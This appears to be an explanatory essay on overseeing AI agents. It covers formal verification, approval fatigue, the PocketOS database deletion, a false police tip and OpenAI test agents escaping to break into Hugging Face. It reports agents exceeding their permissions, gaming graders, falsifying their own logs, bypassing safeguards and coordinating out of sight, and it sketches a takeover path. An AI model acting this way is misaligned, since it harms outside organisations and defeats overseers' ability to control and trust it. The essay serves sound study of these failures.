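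Complicated programs can still be hard to predict. A real computer has a finite memory, so a program running without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. In principle, someone could find out which by waiting. But a memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far more than any computer could ever go through. CSER's researchers accept that a program can be predictable in principle but too complicated to predict in practice, and they consider this a great potential source of risk. The problem is difficult, but people can make progress on it.

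### Proofs about 123 libraries

Programmers made a good deal of progress in checking software in October 2026. They test a library, a package of code that many programs share, by feeding it enormous numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes, a method called fuzzing. A library that survives may still crash on an input that nobody tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the AI developer and a company called Theorem used the AI model Claude to turn such tests for 123 libraries into mathematical proofs. Formal verification, which means proving that code meets a precise description of what it should do, used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

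Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that no input smaller than 64 megabytes will make any of these programs crash or misuse its memory. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

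The proofs are far too long for people to read. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. But nobody has to read them or trust Claude, because a separate program called Rocq checks every step, and Rocq's core is small enough for experts to examine closely. If Claude had made a mistake in a proof, or had tried to pass off a false one, Rocq would have rejected it. This lets people get reliable work from a system they do not fully understand, at least where a machine can check the result.

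They do have to trust the statement Claude proved. Each proof assumes a simplified model of a particular type of processor and of the Linux operating system, with one task running at a time and a fixed amount of memory. No proof was found for some of the programs. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first formally define how the software should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

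The three accidents show why that definition matters. Falcon crashed because it read memory it should not have read, and proofs like Claude's rule out this kind of error. They would also have closed one of the holes the Morris worm used to enter machines. But the worm got into other machines by guessing weak passwords, and a login program that accepts the correct password is working as specified. At Knight, a valid proof that the new version was correct would not have prevented the accident, because the eighth server was running the old one.

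Even so, the project weakens one of Alfonseca and colleagues' arguments. They dismissed formal verification because it was available only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. The 123 libraries are ordinary software that people wrote without planning to prove anything about it, and Anthropic says the work took a few weeks.

Proving that an AI model is safe is much harder because nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough for a proof, and a model's weights contain no separate parts with understandable jobs that we could prove things about one at a time. The halting problem is not the reason, since a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so each calculation is certain to end. A proof, like a test, also does not carry over to an agent that has since rewritten its own code.

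Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by proving properties of an agent's environment. One proof about the seL4 kernel shows that a program cannot alter another program's data without permission. This holds for any program running on the kernel, including one that rewrites itself, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and whoever set up the system assigned the right permissions.

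## AI agents that decide without a person watching

An operating system can enforce an AI agent's permissions, but a person has to choose them, and tight permissions make an agent tiresome to use. A programmer may start by approving every command. After a morning of harmless requests, she may let the agent read files without asking, then edit them, and within a few weeks run any command. Each step seems reasonable because nothing has gone wrong so far.

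Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user meets a dangerous request about once every ten days, and approving everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, so the habit is easy to understand. But approving requests without thinking about them gives no protection. In the off-switch game, deferring to a human who approves everything has exactly the same value as not asking. Developers now also offer agents that ask less often. Anthropic, for example, presents the "auto mode" of its coding agent as "a safer way to skip permissions".

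### How much one person can check

If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, a supervisor who spends 30 seconds checking each one needs 16 hours and 40 minutes, enough to keep two people busy full time. Checking a random 1% takes ten minutes, but if the agent takes a single bad action that day, the supervisor has only a 1% chance of finding it.

Random checks work better against a mistake that recurs. If the agent makes the same mistake once a day, a 1% sample has about an even chance of catching it within 69 days. That may be soon enough for a minor mistake, such as a badly formatted invoice.

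The supervisor could use her ten minutes better by checking only the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers. If only 20 of the 2,000 actions are like this, she can check them all. But somebody has to sort the actions first, and an action's effects may not be obvious from the command that causes it.

Some failures are visible only across many actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. The machine had lost money by the end of the month. A shopkeeper might have a good reason for any one of those discounts, so a supervisor needed to check the accounts as well as the individual sales. A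 later version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Developers increasingly use AI to check AI because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of what the company's models had done. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 2,000 people a year. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found four cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, all of which the company already knew about, and nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because an earlier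 search, also by an AI agent, had missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, and Claude may share blind spots with the models it reviews.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in "staging", a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

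To do this the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed its holder to delete data. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the volume's live data along with its backups, because Railway kept both in the same place.

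Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, and his newest backup was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms that were Crane's customers had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. The data was back by the following Thursday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

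When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its own rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the reasoning agents give does not always reflect what drove their actions. The rule that the agent quoted is more informative. It forbade destructive commands in Git, a tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is much worse than any of those commands, but the rule as written did not cover it because it is not a Git command.

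Crane blames the systems around the model more than the model itself, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* notes. He wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens that work for only one purpose, and backups stored apart from the data. Engineers knew all three remedies long before AI agents existed. Keeping backups with the data is the same mistake as putting every emergency generator in one basement.

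### A false tip about a murder

Three months later, on 18 July 2026, another agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and nobody noticed for ten weeks. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It filled in the site's form, posing as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

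The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. As at PocketOS, the agent did something harmful that its list of forbidden actions did not include.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because it went to the site's spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not say why it went to spam. Neither the company nor the police noticed the tip in time to stop it, so the good outcome is weak evidence of how well either would have handled a more convincing message.

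Two days after telling the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this case and several others. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives some of the details:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, under instructions to stop before the last step of a form, submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.
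- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server, and used it to run its own commands there and finish the calculation.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to get public data that normally costs money.
- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had imposed to block unwanted actions.

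Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The company regards the cases as much less serious than the break-ins it reported earlier, and says they had minimal effect on the outside world. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

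The models' use of link shorteners had only a small effect, but it matters because it got them past a limit that Anthropic had set as a safeguard. They bypassed the limit to finish their task, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were trying to avoid being stopped or corrected.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People had trouble supervising machines long before AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The more the machine can do, the less often the operator does the work by hand, so his skills fade and he loses track of what the machine is doing. When he has to step in, the situation is unusual and probably urgent.

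Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated to keep the wings level. By the time the captain switched the autopilot off, it could correct no further. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

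The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits Bainbridge's account closely. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and left the flying to two co-pilots who had no training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude. The sensors were working again within about a minute, but the pilots had pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. They did not understand what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

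During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A user who gets many approval requests from an AI agent is in a similar position, though usually with less at stake.

Airliners are far safer than they were before modern autopilots, partly because airlines make pilots rehearse rare emergencies in simulators. Bainbridge thought that the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on operator training. Few people who use AI agents practise taking over from them.

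### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get her own work done. She has to follow the agent's plan, reasoning, tool use and results, which arrive faster than she can read them, so she falls back on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. According to this argument, the user gets less practice over time at the thinking she needs to notice mistakes.

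Training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a signal of good work, and a tired user approves a short, confident summary more readily than a careful one full of doubts. If developers train on those approvals, the next model will write more confident summaries, which users will examine even less. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

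The evidence for the loss of skill is also incomplete. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write or solve problems rather than supervise agents, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The programmers' shortcuts are more relevant, but people who take shortcuts may still be able to work without them. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that people supervise agents badly even when their skills are intact, and that is enough reason to worry.

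Mitchell and colleagues give two answers to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, and this seems the better answer because developers replace their models so often.

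Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including breaks, rotating reviewers, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They would also separate the person who approves an agent's work from the person who benefits from it. Another idea is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 12 out of 20, the company can estimate that she misses about 40% of errors. If she also checks only 1% of the agent's actions, her chance of catching any single bad action is about six in 1,000. These measures use up some of the time that people hope to save by using an agent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying on AI too much.

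### Stopping and undoing

When people cannot check everything beforehand, they can still use a kill switch if something goes wrong. It prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it. An agent that spreads 2,000 actions evenly over a day takes one every 43 seconds. If a person takes ten minutes to notice a problem, the agent will have taken about 14 more actions, and if it takes ten weeks, 140,000. At PocketOS even a ten-second response would have been too slow, because one command did all the damage.

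Rollback, which means restoring an earlier saved state, works only on systems that the person controls, and only if the agent can't reach the saved copy. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) observes that a filter can catch a harmful sentence, but nobody can filter an email that an agent has already sent. PocketOS got its data back, but only after its customers had spent a Saturday without it. Companies can make some actions reversible by delaying them, for example by keeping deleted data for a week or holding a payment overnight, but the agent's work then takes longer to have any effect.

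A safeguard can also disappear while the agent is running. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the software around the model replaces the earlier text with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and they cite a case in which an agent took destructive actions after this happened. The instruction can be lost without an attacker or a rebellious agent, while the user still believes that the agent will ask.

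A single safety score is a poor basis for deciding how closely to watch an AI agent. Li and colleagues ran 12 models through four safety benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the rankings scored 0.10, a result that could easily occur by chance. A model that ranks as safe on one test may therefore rank as unsafe on another. The comparison covers only three kinds of risk.

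The European Union's AI Act also relies on people watching, requiring that they be able to monitor high-risk systems, intervene and override them. Gardhouse and colleagues find this approach ill-suited to agents, which are meant to work largely without people. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, and many agents may not count as high-risk. For those that do, the EU has postponed the main obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that occasional checks do not let regulators intervene in what an agent is doing.

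### Complacency, speed and a wider range of actions

Two of these difficulties are older than AI agents. Pilots and plant operators grew complacent long before anyone approved an agent's commands without reading them. Knight Capital's trading software, which made no plans of its own, was also too fast for its staff to keep up with.

AI agents can take a wider range of actions than earlier automated systems. An autopilot moves a few control surfaces and adjusts the engines, so engineers can work through the ways it might fail. Knight's software could buy and sell shares but could not search the firm's files for a password. An agent with a browser and a command line can try anything its access allows, and its developers cannot list every sequence of actions beforehand. This limits the use of the fail-safe devices that Wiener discussed.

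People can respond by listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. An agent that could only read web pages would never have sent the Philadelphia tip, whatever its instructions had left out. Security engineers have long given each program only the access it needs. Such limits reduce an AI agent's usefulness more than an ordinary program's, because much of the agent's value lies in finding steps that nobody had thought of. The list also works only where software enforces it, and the agent will find gaps that an ordinary program would never look for. Crane had given his agent a job in the staging environment, but it could also do anything that the token in an unrelated file allowed.

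## The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026

Crane's agent had acted alone when it used a token it came across, but in the summer of 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents pooled what they found. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, on computers it believed it had sealed off from the internet. The agents got out, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this. OpenAI staff had seen the first signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier but had not understood them.

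### Six weeks of warnings

On 8 May, as part of an agent's training, OpenAI gave it a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive. The agent could not open the files because it had no internet access. According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security firm ESET, this happened because a person forgot to supply a file. The agent kept looking for a way to finish the task.

On 12 May another agent found that it lacked a file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note on a server that supplied software to many of the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists this note as the first entry on what became a message board. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but over the next few weeks they used the server to swap requests, files and tips. By 26 May some had reached the internet.

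Around that date, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and going online without permission. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or realise how much it mattered that agents were talking to one another.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. The people on call traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. Although they now knew most of the explanation, they advised that the test did not need to stop.

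Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the server. Staff who came to repair it found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. The staff revoked the agents' credentials, closed the security hole the agents had used and switched to a rebuilt server, which also erased the messages. These changes fixed the known fault but left the agents no less likely to look for another. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

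### The break-in and its discovery

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that keep customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to find the limits of what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 8 July some had got past their restrictions again, reached the internet and set up a new message board.

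METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

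The board soon had something like an organisation. The agent that founded it learned that a newcomer had the same task and a much larger budget left, so it sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents set up personal mailboxes and told one another to wait or go ahead. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name, they began signing important messages cryptographically. They were also clumsy, overwriting one another's work, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

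On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials publicly exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. In under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

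At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to law enforcement. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose they were or which model they used. Its log contained more than 17,000 events, equivalent to about one every 15 seconds for three days. Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because it was full of attack code. They then switched to an open-weight model they could run themselves.

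The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's agents were still active. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and an alert that day led staff to investigate. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) admitted its role on 21 July.

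### Why the agents kept going

METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how their test was graded, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

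OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, and the two motives overlapped. In METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR used AI to sort these motives and did not have time to check the results closely.

OpenAI traces the agents' conduct partly to its own training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. Elaborate cheating like this became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

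The agents also had no good way to give up. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of them may have no solution, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to use the board.

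Agents then picked up goals from one another. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents without the tool. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task covered only the test program. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization. Some agents ended their own runs in experiments that could help only the others.

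A few agents refused, including one that described the break-in as "clearly unethical" and left the board. But no agent told a person what was happening, and METR found at most six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Giving test agents a simple way to report a problem would take little effort, though nobody knows how many would have used it.

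OpenAI's account of the causes is plausible, but the evidence that training played a role is mostly that bad behaviour increased during training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run a stronger test by removing part of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

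METR's evidence also has limits. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which concentrated on a single week. Three researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist called the model's analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The message count comes from the server's records, so it is more reliable than any claim about the agents' goals.

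### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, says the runs affected three organisations and the earliest dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A fourth case became known later.

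Claude did not have to break out of anything. The instructions told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines connected. Three models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
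- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry. It had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

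Anthropic considers the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is fair for the model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which had the relevant fact and kept attacking. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The Mythos 5 case also shows how a false instruction can weaken a safeguard, since learning not to attack real systems does little to restrain a model whose testers tell it that nothing around it is real.

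Deliberately giving a model internet access also carries risks. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which it was meant to have access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Alignment failure, negligence or normal accident

People who agree on the facts of the OpenAI case still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, sees it mainly as a warning about the aims of AI systems. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) compares it with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, when single agents edited the tests they had to pass or opened answer files. In the OpenAI case, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, some sacrificed their own chances, and many looked for ways to falsify the record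 of what they did. To Cotra this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra thinks the rest of the way would begin with agents that keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They would tamper with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Cotra expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months, and doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

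The comparison over six months shows a direction, but the 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The agents also had a narrow aim, a passing score on a test, and they worked towards it so openly that investigators could read their plans. One commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right term for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. This is only partly reassuring, because trying very hard to complete a task is enough to make a system work against its owner, as Soares's example of the broom shows.

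WeLiveSecurity calls the incident a human failing, and plenty of evidence supports this. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, let large numbers of them share a server, and did not run its usual monitoring on the tests. It also left the instructions and software it uses for customers out of the hacking tests, where it arguably needed them most. It later found that these can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems during ExploitGym. Another commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not tested on a machine with no connection to the internet or to other machines.

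In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the barrier, and the agents got through by finding flaws nobody had known about. Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they broke out, since an ordinary program on the same badly guarded machines would have stayed where it was. Better security would have prevented this break-in without changing what the agents were inclined to do.

The Foundation for American Innovation considers the escape a normal accident in Perrow's sense, the kind that complex systems produce however well people run them. It argues that society should treat such accidents as "a gift" when people can find out what happened, as they could with the Morris worm. It would rather build the capacity to respond than ban whole categories of experiments. It also points out that Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal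 would not have done.

Part of the incident fits Perrow's theory well. Impossible tasks, persistent agents, a shared server and training in teamwork were each unremarkable, but together they produced something OpenAI had not planned for. However, staff saw the message board in May and again in June. As with the control rods at Chernobyl, somebody in the organisation knew about the danger beforehand, so the accident is hard to call unforeseeable. People learn from accidents only if they hear about them. The US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told reporters that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. In Europe, the reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

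The security reading best explains how the harm happened and offers the quickest remedies. Cotra's reading matters more for the future because it concerns the part of the problem that better barriers don't fix.

### Enough time and too little understanding

The people in charge had time to stop the agents, unlike the apprentice in Wiener's example of the broom. The break-in came forty-six days after the agents first accessed the internet and two weeks after the alert of 27 June. Anyone who had understood the message board could have stopped the tests well before the break-in. Speed mattered only in the last stage, when the agents spread through Hugging Face's network over a weekend.

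OpenAI says that its present monitoring system, in which AI reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company improved the system with hindsight. Since an alert only helps if someone acts on it, OpenAI now also requires the people on call to pause the activity after the most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have had to establish this to let the test continue, assuming that the system had rated the alert as serious enough.

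The agents did some things that count as opposing the people overseeing them, but there is little sign that they were trying to stay in operation. The definition of opposition used here ignores motives, so dodging a security check counts if it keeps people from stopping the agent, and the agents did some of that. They often looked for ways around automated security checks, and they researched how to falsify their own records. METR found that they did this to deceive the automated grader and only rarely thought about deceiving people. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents assumed that its service was down and waited for it to come back. OpenAI's description of the shutdown mentions no resistance, though staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

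OpenAI could still recall the model because it was running on the company's own machines, but finding every copy took time. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July.

### Whether any agent changed itself

Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that any agent altered its own weights. The agents did keep notes for one another, and keeping notes is the mildest form of self-modification. An agent that read the board acted differently afterwards, although its model was the same. The founder's notes let its successor continue a project that would otherwise have ended with the founder's run.

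METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had tampered with the software that carried out their commands, so that the record no longer matched what the computer had done. People read these transcripts to find out what an agent has been doing. The changes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones that it had missed.

OpenAI changed the weights through training. The research model was still in training while agents were using the first message board, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for improvising ways to communicate. The agents' conduct therefore probably helped shape the model that later agents ran on, although none of them had chosen this. Rebuilding the server in July erased the agents' writing but did not undo the model's training.

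WeLiveSecurity attributes the second message board to notes that survived the rebuild and guided the new agents, but OpenAI says the rebuild cleared those notes. METR's transcripts fit OpenAI's account better. They show that the agent that started the main board experimented with the server for about seven hours before it thought of leaving messages there. This looks more like a tendency to search for a way out than like following instructions from earlier agents.

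The case is strong evidence about autonomy, because hundreds of agents set their own intermediate goals, divided the work and carried on for days without a person directing them. It is much weaker evidence about self-modification, because the agents did nearly all of this with a model that stayed fixed while they ran. They could pass on what they had gained without changing the model. On 19 July, for example, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access.

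## AI agents that rewrite themselves

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that stayed fixed while they worked. Other researchers build agents that are designed to change themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes one of the earliest detailed designs, which is also the most cautious. Its program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help.

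The program starts with two parts, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher begins with axioms about the program's computer, starting code and surroundings, and about a utility function that scores how well things go. It looks for new code and a proof that switching to that code now has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. Carrying on includes searching further, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. The new code may replace the whole program, including the proof searcher.

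Requiring a proof for every rewrite would be a good way to deal with tests going out of date, because each change would come with its own guarantee. But the proof guarantees only that the change serves the utility function people wrote at the start. In Schmidhuber's main example, that function adds up rewards over the machine's lifetime, and he allows for the possibility that the machine's own actions extend that lifetime. A rewrite that made the machine harder to switch off could therefore pass with a valid proof.

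A Gödel machine must also reject any improvement that it cannot prove to be beneficial. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also fail to prove many statements that are provable. Proof is even less practical for agents built on language models. An extra tool might help or hinder a coding agent, depending on how its developers trained the model, and nobody knows how to prove which it will do.

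### Trial in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up on proof and tested each change instead. Their system breeds coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code around it. It repeats the same cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds a single agent with two tools, a command line and an editor that can only overwrite whole files.
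2. A second language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough, and sometimes on a further 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

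Only about half of the child agents in the main experiment could still edit code. The system discarded the others because they could not have continued the process.

Better agents have more children. The system gives each agent a weight and picks parents in proportion to it:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the system is about as likely to pick it as the weaker one. This keeps the search from following a single line of descent. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents, and when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, the result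 was much worse.

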